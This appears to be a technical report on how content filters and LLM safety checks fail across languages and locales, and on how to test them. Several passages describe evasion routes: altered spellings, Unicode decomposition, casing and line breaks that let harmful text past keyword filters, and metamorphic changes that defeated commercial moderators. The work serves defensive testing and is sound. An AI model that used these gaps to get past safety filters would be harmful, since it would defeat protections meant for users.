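Languages on the list can also produce odd results. Pierre-Yves (2025), in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, reported that Azure's filter blocked a harmless French instruction telling a chatbot to ask whether users prefer formal or informal address. Yoshioka (2025) found that a Japanese prompt containing only the word *dorayaki*, a filled pancake, was refused when the first part was in hiragana (どら焼き) but not in katakana (ドラ焼き). He had turned off all the content filters, so the refusal may have come from the model or from a check he couldn't configure. Each case is one user's report, and neither gives an error rate.

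Microsoft's severity thresholds are easy to set the wrong way. "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards, and "High" flags only the most severe text. Microsoft nevertheless describes "Low" as the least restrictive setting and "High" as the most restrictive, which reverses the ordinary meaning of "restrictive", so a developer who picked "High" to be cautious would block the least.

### A missed word in Cantonese

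A developer's experience with Azure in January 2025 shows why a company might add a word list to a classifier, and that the word list can fail too. henry_coding101 (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, found that the classifier rated a prompt containing a Cantonese term for cutting one's wrists "safe" for self-harm. Chinese is one of the eight listed languages, but the list doesn't show whether the training data included vocabulary specific to Cantonese.

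The developer then made a block list with a single regular expression, which matches any of three characters for "cut" followed by the character for "hand". This pattern blocked the prompt. An exact entry for one spelling would have missed the other two, because Unicode treats the three as separate characters and no normalization form merges them.

When GPT-4o mini wrote a reply that contained the term, the output filter returned an error with the message that the contents were not filtered, and the reply went through. The model evidently didn't know the term, because it wrongly explained it as clapping one's hands. The reply gave no information about self-harm.

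This is one user's report, and the forum replies offer general advice without confirming a cause. It still shows how an application built on such a service could miss a filter failure. The unfiltered reply had the finish reason "stop", which normally marks a complete answer, so an application that checked only that field would have treated the reply as having passed the filter. The application also needs to check for the error and, if there is one, withhold the text or check it some other way.

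### NeMo Guardrails and two open-source scanners

When a NeMo Guardrails check blocks a message, the toolkit can reply in the user's language. NVIDIA provides refusal messages in English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French, Hindi, Japanese, Arabic and Thai, and users of any other language get the English one. A small program detects the language in about 12 millionths of a second. It was right for 99.71% of 40,500 texts in one test and 99.35% of 336,283 in another. Very short or mixed-language messages are harder, and neither figure is specific to them.

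These messages can affect refusal counts. A detector that searches only for English phrases would miss *Lo siento, no puedo responder a eso*, the Spanish default. All nine defaults are shorter than 50 characters, so the length rule that Kashif and colleagues used would catch them, but a company can replace them with longer messages.

The nine languages do not show which languages the toolkit can screen, because that depends on the safety model the developer connects to it. NeMo Guardrails searches the model's answer for English keywords to decide whether the text may pass. "Safe" and "no" allow it, while "unsafe" and "yes" block it. The word "unsafe" contains "safe", so the code must either check for "unsafe" first or look for whole words. NVIDIA warns that a developer who writes a new prompt may have to change this logic. If the prompt asks "Is this message safe?", a model that answers "yes"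 has approved the message, but the standard keyword search would block it. The search also finds no keyword when a model answers a German prompt with *ja* or *nein*.

LiteLLM's prebuilt categories match single words at word boundaries and phrases as substrings. If the scanner, which is a Python program, finds boundaries with Python's standard \b, it will miss a one-word Chinese entry unless the word has a space or punctuation on each side, which it usually won't in the middle of a sentence. The scanner can also check a response piece by piece as it streams. LiteLLM doesn't explain whether it holds back text between pieces, which it would have to do to catch a word split across two of them. A developer can settle both points by reading the code or testing a few harmless entries. LiteLLM also has a mode that only logs matches, so a company can check a new list for false alarms before using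 it to block anything.

Protect AI's example for LLM Guard's prompt scanner shows how easily a keyword list can go wrong, even in English. The example bans the names of financial companies, ignores case and uses substring mode. One of the names is "Citi", so the scanner would flag "Which cities should I visit?" The accompanying text describes the example as matching whole words, which would avoid this false alarm, but substring mode also matches parts of words. The list is also missing a comma between "Chase" and "M1 Finance", so Python joins them into "ChaseM1 Finance", and the scanner would miss both names when they appear on their own.

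### The same filter on different machines

Suppose a company writes a filter in Java with two entries, "kill" and "café". The code reads each message using the machine's default encoding and lower-cases it using the default locale. The messages "KILL" and "CAFÉ" arrive in UTF-8. The table shows what happens in five places.

| Where the filter runs | KILL | CAFÉ |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop set to US English and UTF-8 | found | found |
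| Server set to Turkish and UTF-8 | missed | found |
| Container with no locale set, Java 17 | found | missed |
| The same container, Java 18 | found | found |
| Android phone set to Turkish | missed | found |

The Turkish misses come from the case rules explained earlier. The container has no locale set, so Linux falls back to a neutral one and Java 17 defaults to ASCII encoding. Java then decodes the two bytes of É as two replacement characters. Java 18 made UTF-8 the default on every machine, which fixes the filter without a code change. An upgrade can also break a filter, as the PHP example showed.

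On a server, an administrator can keep the locale and library versions constant. On a phone, the user chooses the locale and the operating system supplies some of the Unicode data, so two people with the same app may get different results. Specifying the encoding and case rules in the code is safer. In Java, specifying UTF-8 and Locale.ROOT would let the filter find both words in all five rows.

Changing a container's base system can also affect a stored list. Alpine Linux, which is popular because it is small, uses the C library musl instead of glibc. The two libraries sort text differently, so moving from a glibc-based system to Alpine can cause the index failures described earlier.

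Other settings determine whether a filter runs at all:

- **A list in the wrong place.** LiteLLM accepts a custom category file only from certain folders unless the administrator allows others. If it rejects the file, the category stays switched on with no rules. The only sign is a line in the startup log.
- **A setting in the request.** In Foundry, a request can name its own guardrail, which overrides the one attached to the model. For requests that include an image, Microsoft doesn't support this and applies the default guardrail. A block list attached only through the request would therefore stop working when the user adds a picture.
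- **Too little room for an answer.** Some safety models write out their reasoning before the verdict. If they reach the length limit first, NeMo Guardrails receives an empty answer, which it typically treats as unsafe.

The first two faults let harmful text through without an error message, so they could last for months. The third blocks harmless messages, which users will soon report. NeMo Guardrails' language detector has a milder version of the problem. By default, it downloads a 125-megabyte model the first time it runs, which may take 10 to 20 seconds. A container without internet access can't download the model, but it can use a smaller one that comes with the software.

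### Keyword libraries required in China

In most countries, companies decide how long their blocklists should be. China has had an official recommendation for public generative AI services since February 2024, when its cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (TC260-003). The document recommends a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries. The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, keeps this number in its reference annex.

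TC260-003 also specifies that the library should cover 17 of the 31 risks listed in an appendix. It recommends at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under "core socialist values", which range from inciting the overthrow of the state to violence and pornography, and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, and the provider can choose how to distribute the other 7,500. The remaining 14 risks include unfair competition and violations of privacy, which are hard to recognize from single words. The document requires classifiers to cover all 31 risks.

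The figures count entries, so a provider could add the traditional spelling of every simplified entry and come closer to 10,000 without covering a new subject. A list's size alone is therefore a poor guide to its recall.

A very long list also raises the risk of false alarms, which TC260-003 limits. In its tests, a service should refuse at least 95% of a set of unacceptable questions and no more than 5% of a second set that it is meant to answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups. A filter that blocked every message with a politically sensitive word would probably exceed the 5% limit.

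A library of the recommended minimum size would exactly fill a Bedrock word filter or a single Foundry block list, leaving no room for the weekly additions that the annex calls for. The provider could start a second list in Foundry, but in Bedrock it would have to delete an old entry for each new one or run its own filter.

### Word lists for training data

A word list used to filter training data determines what the model learns from, so fixing a mistake in the list also requires retraining the model. In a chat filter, a mistake affects one message at a time and stops once someone corrects the list.

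The best-documented example is C4, a collection of English web pages that Google made in 2019 to train its T5 model. Google removed every page that contained an entry from a public list of about 400 obscene or otherwise "bad" words. Employees of the picture agency Shutterstock had compiled the list to keep them out of search suggestions, where a false alarm does little harm. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without this step.

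| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |
| Removed | 30 million (8%) | 42 billion (21%) |

The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the pages that stayed. Longer texts are more likely to contain a listed word, so a rule that removes a whole page for one match disproportionately removes long documents.

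Dodge and colleagues then grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by their vocabulary. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of the documents that a statistical model classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as white American English. The model only estimates dialect, but its errors are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

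For mC4, the multilingual successor to C4, Google collected pages in 101 languages and again removed those containing listed words. The public list covers fewer than 30 languages, so most of the 101 have no list, and some of the lists that exist are far shorter than the English one. The same rule therefore removed many English pages but none in languages without a list, such as Swahili or Uzbek. A model trained on English text from mC4 and one trained on the same amount of Uzbek text would have seen very different shares of obscene material, and of the kinds of medical and legal pages that the filter removed from C4.

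The technical terms in the 2025 Deep Ignorance blocklist have fewer everyday meanings than sexual words. Even so, the blocklist alone would have removed more than 9% of the documents in the last phase of training, a slightly larger share than C4 lost to its 400-word blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier that cleared nearly half of the matching documents, whereas Google removed every page that matched C4's list.

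## How robustness across languages and locales is tested

A filter can fail because of its code, its blocklist or the machine it runs on. Developers can test the code to check whether a listed word still matches when the locale or encoding changes. They also need realistic messages in each language to measure how much harmful text the filter catches and how much harmless text it blocks.

### Running the code under several locales

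The simplest check is to run a program's existing tests again under other locales. The developers of Lucene, an open-source search library written in Java, made it a rule that all tests should pass under different locales. Lucene's *Fix remaining localization test failures in lucene* describes running the whole suite under several locales, fixing what fails and adding permanent tests so the faults don't return. Turkish belongs in every such set because it has both a dotted and a dotless i. In 2014, a Lucene developer still had to change a test that failed under a Turkish default locale (uschindler, 2014, *Revision 1635549*).

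Atlassian's *JIRA does not run under a Turkish locale* describes a fault that a test run under a Turkish locale would probably expose. JIRA, a program for tracking software projects, could seem to start normally on a Turkish machine, but some operations failed. The log contained an error about an unknown database column called "?D", presumably because Turkish rules capitalize "id" as "İD". The only workaround was to start the program under an English locale.

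The Apache Lucene test framework also picks locales at random, which covers more of them over many runs but makes failures harder to reproduce. According to Apache Lucene's *Tests may not be repeatable across different platforms/ JVMs*, the framework chose from the machine's list of locales, which differs between systems. The same random number could therefore select Turkish on one computer and Thai on another. Recording the locale's name with each failure solves this.

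A test can also pass because the Turkish locale is missing. A developer on a Python mailing list suspected that tests passed on many machines only because nobody had installed it. The test should therefore first check that the locale is active, for instance by confirming that the platform's own lower-case function turns I into ı.

Testing with random locales also revealed faults in third-party software. A team testing a plug-in with Lucene's framework found that Apache Derby, a database the tests relied on, failed to start under some locales. The team complained that the results were confusing, but a company that ships a filter with such a database would want to know about these failures.

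### Static checks and properties

A static check looks for errors in source code without running it. SonarSource, which makes code analysis tools, has a rule that flags Java's toLowerCase() and toUpperCase() when the programmer doesn't specify a locale. SonarSource warns that the resulting bugs can be almost impossible to reproduce on the developer's machine. A rule like this would probably have caught the flaw in Spring's list of forbidden fields.

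The check doesn't test whether Locale.ROOT suits the text, so it passes code that lower-cases Turkish messages by the default rules. It also doesn't examine database collation or server settings.

Developers can also state properties that must hold for any text and have a program test them on thousands of examples. The most useful one here is that composed and decomposed versions of a message get the same verdict. The following pseudocode combines properties with the locale runs:

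```
for locale in [English, Turkish, German, Lithuanian]:
    start the filter under locale
    confirm that locale is active

    for entry in blocklist:
        assert verdict(entry) == FLAG

    for text, expected in examples:
        assert verdict(text) == expected
        assert verdict(NFC(text)) == expected
        assert verdict(NFD(text)) == expected
        assert key(key(text)) == key(text)
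```

The first loop inside checks that every entry matches itself. This check fails if the program converts the list and the message differently or searches the list in the wrong order. The last line checks that converting a text twice gives the same matching key as converting it once. The examples need known verdicts because a filter that never flagged anything would satisfy every property that only requires verdicts to be equal.

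### Metamorphic tests of moderation software

Labelling thousands of messages by hand is slow. A metamorphic test reduces this work by changing a message in a way that shouldn't affect the filter's verdict, then comparing the verdicts before and after the change. Researchers call the expected link between the two results a metamorphic relation. The tester can see whether the verdicts differ without knowing the right one for either message.

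*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to text moderation software. The researchers first read 2,000 English and Chinese messages to see how people alter text to avoid moderation. Annotators judged that 1,476 of the messages were toxic and that 121 of those had been deliberately altered. From these, the researchers derived eleven relations, which change characters, words or whole sentences, and implemented all eleven in both languages.

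They then tested three commercial products and two academic models on whichever of abuse, spam and pornography each system covered. For each system, they changed only the texts it had flagged as toxic. The error-finding rate is the share of changed texts that the system no longer flagged. Two annotators rated 1,100 changed sentences, which averaged 4.51 out of 5 for still being toxic and 4.12 for being realistic.

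The table shows the results for abusive text. The last column gives the rate for whichever single relation caused the most errors.

| System | Sentences tried | Flagged before any change | Highest error-finding rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective | 1,633 | 1,306 (80%) | 83.9% |
| Baidu | 1,515 | 985 (65%) | 38.0% |
| Huawei | 1,515 | 598 (39%) | 77.4% |
| Academic model | 1,633 | 659 (40%) | 91.2% |

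Huawei's error-finding rate looks slightly better than Google's, but the two products were tested on different sentences, and the rate excludes the 61% of abusive sentences that Huawei's product missed before anyone changed them. A test report should therefore also give recall on the unchanged text.

Some changes to the text caused no errors in Baidu's product. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rules that clean up the text before it reaches the classifier, and they cite a Baidu patent for such a step. This supports normalizing text even when a trained model makes the decision.

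The researchers also retrained an abuse classifier on 300 of the changed texts that had fooled it. The share of changed texts that fooled it fell from 12–81% to 0–5.9%, and its accuracy on the original test set stayed about the same. Because they trained and tested it on the same kinds of changes, the result doesn't show that the classifier would withstand others.

The experiment used only toxic texts, so it couldn't measure false alarms. A system that flagged every text would have had an error-finding rate of zero.

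Researchers later extended the method to other systems. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, tested five commercial products on recordings and found maximum error-finding rates between 16.7% and 51.1%. For language models, *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports 191 relations drawn from a review of 1,024 papers. The researchers implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three models.

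One advantage of metamorphic tests is that they can use unlabelled text. According to *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), they found 11% of failures that traditional tests missed. They also raised false alarms, partly because an automatic change can alter a text's meaning. A mismatch between the model's two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. In one example from the paper, the first answer was correct and the second was not.

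A failure is easier to repair in a keyword filter than in a language model. If a decomposed word gets past a filter, the developer can print the keys that the filter compares and see which step left them different. *From Untestable to Testable* notes that the cause of a language model's failure may lie in billions of parameters, trained on data that the tester never saw.

Recent work applies these tests to safety in several languages. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LLMSafetyChoice, a multilingual benchmark by Xing and colleagues with seven relations for checking whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent. The paper's own method uses the safety claims in a model's documentation to decide which prompts to test and whether the model should refuse. A filter's documentation could be used in the same way. If it lists French as a supported language,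 for instance, the tests should cover French capitals with and without accents.

### Functional tests and harmless neighbours

A functional test checks one ability at a time with short examples written for that purpose. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) tests hate speech detectors this way in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin and Polish. Its 36,582 examples cover 34 abilities, 25 to 27 of them in each language. Native speakers wrote the examples from an English set, adapting idioms and insults instead of translating them literally. Three other native speakers checked each example.

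About 30% of the examples are harmless but resemble hate speech. They include positive statements about a minority, swearing that attacks nobody, and replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. A detector that relies on individual words will flag many of them.

Röttger and colleagues used the collection to test a multilingual model that they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Its F1 score, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, was 84.7 out of 100 on ordinary Spanish test posts and 69.5 on the Spanish functional tests. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for four kinds of example.

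| Kind of example | Arabic | Hindi | Italian | Mandarin | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat (hateful) | 85 | 84 | 89 | 98 | 76 |
| Swearing that attacks nobody (harmless) | 61 | 57 | 79 | 74 | 92 |
| Positive statement about a group (harmless) | 48 | 40 | 81 | 76 | 74 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate (harmless) | 10 | 17 | 38 | 44 | 61 |

The model caught most threats in all five languages, but in Arabic it wrongly flagged nine in ten replies that condemned hate. Across all ten languages, its F1 varied by less than 8 points for hateful examples but by nearly 24 for harmless ones. A test with only hateful examples would have missed most of the difference between languages.

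Polish had the table's lowest score for threats and its highest for condemnations. This suggests that the model flags less in Polish overall, so a lower threshold for Polish might help more than better training data. The Hindi examples are in Latin letters, so the low Hindi scores don't show how the model handles Devanagari.

Several teams have since built similar collections:

- *HateCheckHIn* (2022) has 28 existing kinds of test in Hindi and adds six multilingual ones. All the models it tested did very poorly on the added six.
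- *SGHateCheck* (2024) covers Singapore's languages, with 28 tests for Singlish, the local form of English, 26 for Mandarin and 21 each for Malay and Tamil. The researchers left spelling variants out of the Malay and Tamil tests to make translation easier.
- *SEAHateCheck* (2026) adds Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with 22 tests for each, and includes spelling variants in Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese.
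- *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) uses a language model to write the examples. One of them calls for the eradication of heterosexual people but counts as harmless, because it was meant to show abuse of a group that hate speech rules don't protect. The original collection does protect groups defined by sexual orientation, so people still need to check generated examples.

Testers should pair each harmful message with a similar harmless one. Some of the harmless messages should use the listed word in an innocent sense, such as "kill the lights" for "kill". Others should contain a different word that looks similar, such as German *Waffel* (waffle) for *Waffe* (weapon), or Turkish *sıkı* (tight), which becomes a vulgar word if the filter converts *ı* to *i*. A word list can pass the first kind only by dropping the entry, so those failures measure how much keeping the entry blocks harmless messages. Failures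 of the second kind usually come from character conversion or word-boundary handling and can often be fixed.

### A test plan for five languages

Suppose a chat service supports English, German, Turkish, Persian and Vietnamese. For each language, speakers write 140 harmful messages and 300 harmless ones, including a neighbour for every harmful message. A program then makes up to four changed versions of each:

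1. **Capitals**, following the rules of the language. Persian has none.
2. **Decomposed characters**, produced by applying NFD.
3. **An accepted alternative spelling or character**, such as a curly apostrophe in English, *ss* for ß in German, a missing circumflex in Turkish *kâğıt* (paper), an Arabic kaf in Persian, or a different position for the tone mark in Vietnamese *hòa* (peace).
4. **A line break in place of a space.** This matters most in Vietnamese, which puts spaces between syllables, so that a single word such as *vũ khí* (weapon) contains one.

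The 2,200 original messages become 10,560 checks, which a keyword filter can finish in seconds. The changes made to the messages also need testing. For example, Python's upper() produces incorrect Turkish capitals, and a test that used them would measure how the filter handles a misspelling.

The table shows made-up results for a filter that lowercases text by the default rules and doesn't normalize it. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate, as percentages.

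| Language | Unchanged | Capitals | Decomposed | Alternative spelling | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 / 12 | 93 / 12 | 93 / 12 | 90 / 12 | 91 / 12 |
| German | 91 / 10 | 89 / 10 | 66 / 7 | 78 / 9 | 91 / 10 |
| Turkish | 90 / 9 | 38 / 6 | 34 / 4 | 86 / 9 | 88 / 9 |
| Persian | 90 / 11 | – | 84 / 10 | 41 / 5 | 85 / 10 |
| Vietnamese | 91 / 10 | 91 / 10 | 6 / 1 | 83 / 9 | 52 / 6 |

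The filter's results are almost equal across the five languages when the text is unchanged. In decomposed Vietnamese, however, where most words have accents, it finds hardly anything. Its false-positive rate is also lowest there, because it flags almost nothing. When Turkish text is put in capitals, the false-positive rate falls from 9% to 6% even if the filter starts to flag *sıkı*, because it no longer raises some other false alarms. The tester should therefore report both the rates and the individual messages whose verdict changed.

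**Number of messages.** To estimate a recall *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, a test needs about this many harmful messages:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 139 messages that the filter should catch (3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025). If recall turns out to be 60%, the same margin takes 369. Each language needs its own sample, and the messages should contain different blocklist entries, because fifty sentences with the same listed word mostly repeat one result. Changed versions of a message don't count as new messages either, but they make it easier to compare the columns of the table.

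A filter that flags none of 300 harmless test messages could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1% on messages of that kind. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent trials would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At a 1% rate, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them.

If 92% of the service's messages are in English and 2% are in each of the four other languages, average recall on decomposed text is 0.92 × 93 + 0.02 × (66 + 34 + 84 + 6), or about 89%. That figure would look acceptable in a report, but Vietnamese users would have almost no protection on devices that send decomposed text. Weighting each language equally lowers the average to 57%, which shows that there is a problem but not which languages it affects.

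It is better to publish the result for every cell and set a minimum for each. But the lowest of many results is partly due to chance. If 24 independent cells each had a true recall of 90% and were tested with 140 messages, the lowest measured recall would typically be about 85%. A tester can recheck a cell slightly below the minimum with new messages, but a result as low as 6% doesn't need a second test.

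### Translated, adapted and native test items

Translating one set of messages into every language takes little work and lets results be compared directly, because each language gets the same requests. But translated test messages can have the same errors and gaps as translated training data. Adapting the messages to each language, as Röttger and colleagues did, makes them more realistic but weakens the comparison, and they acknowledge that their scores are not strictly comparable across languages. Messages written from scratch in each language are the most realistic but have no counterparts in the other languages.

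Even human translations of test prompts need checking. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with translations into nine languages. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated the 945 translations into their languages. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of the translations. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming it up, and "drugs" had become "medicine".

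Some of the English originals were doubtful too. A language model rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about protecting a credit card from criminals. If a filter passes a prompt like that, the test wrongly counts it as a miss.

The best compromise is to test a keyword filter on two sets of messages in each language, one translated and one written by native speakers. Testers can use the translated set to compare results across languages, but only the native set is sure to contain the words that speakers really use. Testers should report the two results separately, because a blocklist translated from English will do well on messages translated the same way.

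### Translating only part of a prompt

Many messages mix languages, so testers also have to decide which words to translate. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined how this choice affects a model's refusals. They divided each prompt into a request (what the model should produce) and an operation (what that output is about). In the harmless prompt "Write a leaflet that can help people learn to swim", the request is "Write a leaflet" and the operation is "help people learn to swim". They kept the connecting words in English.

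The researchers began with 300 harmful prompts. Each prompt had two parts, and each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine combinations. The outputs of three language models agreed well enough on the two parts for 245 prompts, and 190 passed automatic checks of meaning and readability in all nine combinations.

The main comparison was between prompts with only the request translated and prompts with only the operation translated into the same language. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model refused when the request was translated, with 95% confidence intervals.

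| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | +5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | +1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

Running many comparisons makes it more likely that one looks significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, no differences remained significant for Gemini or DeepSeek, the two models in the original plan. The only result that remained significant was the Spanish one for Mistral, a model they had added after seeing the first results.

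In the prompts that the researchers built, the operations were also longer than the requests, averaging 14.3 characters in Chinese compared with 5.3. The difference in results may therefore come from how much text was translated rather than which part. Only 50 harmless prompts passed the checks, too few to tell whether the effect is specific to harmful ones.

The selection of prompts also limits the result, because the automatic checks removed all 28 copyright prompts among the 245 and 14 of the 17 about chemical or biological harm. The refusal labels seem reliable, since the main LLM judge agreed with human annotators on 182 of 185 responses. They agreed on whether a response gave unsafe help in 178 of 185 cases.

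Zhou and colleagues recommend recording the language of each part of a mixed-language text and how much of the text is translated. This would also help in testing keyword filters, because a blocklist can find a word only in a language it covers. If a text is labeled only "half English, half Spanish," a tester can't tell whether the listed word was in the English half.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

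A model might give more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English because it is weaker in Swahili, because Swahili is harder for every model, or because a few prompts lost their meaning in translation. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate student ability and question difficulty together. Their study measures how safely language models respond, mainly by refusing, and doesn't test keyword filters.

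Researchers tested 16 base models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the responses, and the researchers reduced its scores to "safe" or "unsafe". On a sample of 300 responses, its verdicts matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

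The formula gives the probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L*:

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

- **σ** is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). It turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.
- **θⱼ** is the model's general safety, measured in English.
- **δⱼL** is the adjustment for this model in this language. A negative value means that the model is less safe there than in English.
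- **βᵢ** is the difficulty of the prompt in English, meaning how hard it is to respond to safely.
- **γL** is the extra difficulty of the language for all models and prompts.
- **τᵢL** is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, after the other terms have accounted for what they can.
- **αᵢ** shows how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

For a model with θ = 1 and a prompt with β = 0 and α = 1, the probability of a safe response in English is σ(1), or 73%, because δ, γ and τ are all zero in English. In another language with δ = −0.2, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5, the brackets contain 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the probability is 50%. The raw rates would show only this fall, while the formula also shows that half of it is due to the particular prompt.

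Many combinations of values could fit the same responses, so the researchers added two constraints. They chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave similarly in every language and kept τ close to zero for those. For the other prompts, they made the estimation favour values of τ near zero unless the data clearly supported other values.

English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

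The 22 configurations come from only six base models, so they aren't 22 independent cases. DeepSeek's overall unsafe rate was only about 3%, which leaves little room for a large difference between languages. But the pattern held when each of the other nine languages replaced English as the reference, with 19 to 22 configurations still least safe in English.

Zhang and colleagues also considered whether Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it didn't understand the prompts. In the four languages they checked, about 2% of its responses showed signs of this, and leaving those responses out changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. In a second set of prompts, XSafety, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, and the researchers don't know why.

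Average translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ across all the prompts, but bad translations still mattered in individual cases. Among the translations that native speakers rated, τ averaged 0.58 for the poor ones and 0.13 for the good ones. The mistranslated Bengali question about the car had a τ of 8.2, and only 43% of the responses to it counted as safe. Correcting a few such items could therefore improve a test more than slightly improving every translation.

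Other large values of τ occurred without translation errors. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ values and saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the US Social Security number. Because the sample was so small, the researchers treat these mismatches only as a possible cause.

The formula was tested by hiding some of the results and predicting them from the rest. The score is the chance of ranking a safe result above an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The formula scored 0.94 when results were hidden at random and 0.875 when a whole language was hidden. When a family of models was hidden, the formula scored 0.834, while a simple table of how often other models had responded safely to each prompt in each language scored 0.863.

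The study is limited to closed models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, and to prompts translated from English. The researchers chose the 40 reference prompts with their own method, which can fail if many prompts become harder in the same direction. The judge may also be less reliable in some languages. Three LLM judges agreed less often in Javanese (0.66 on a scale where 1 is full agreement) than in Korean (0.80), and errors in the judge's labels can be mistaken for differences in the models' safety.
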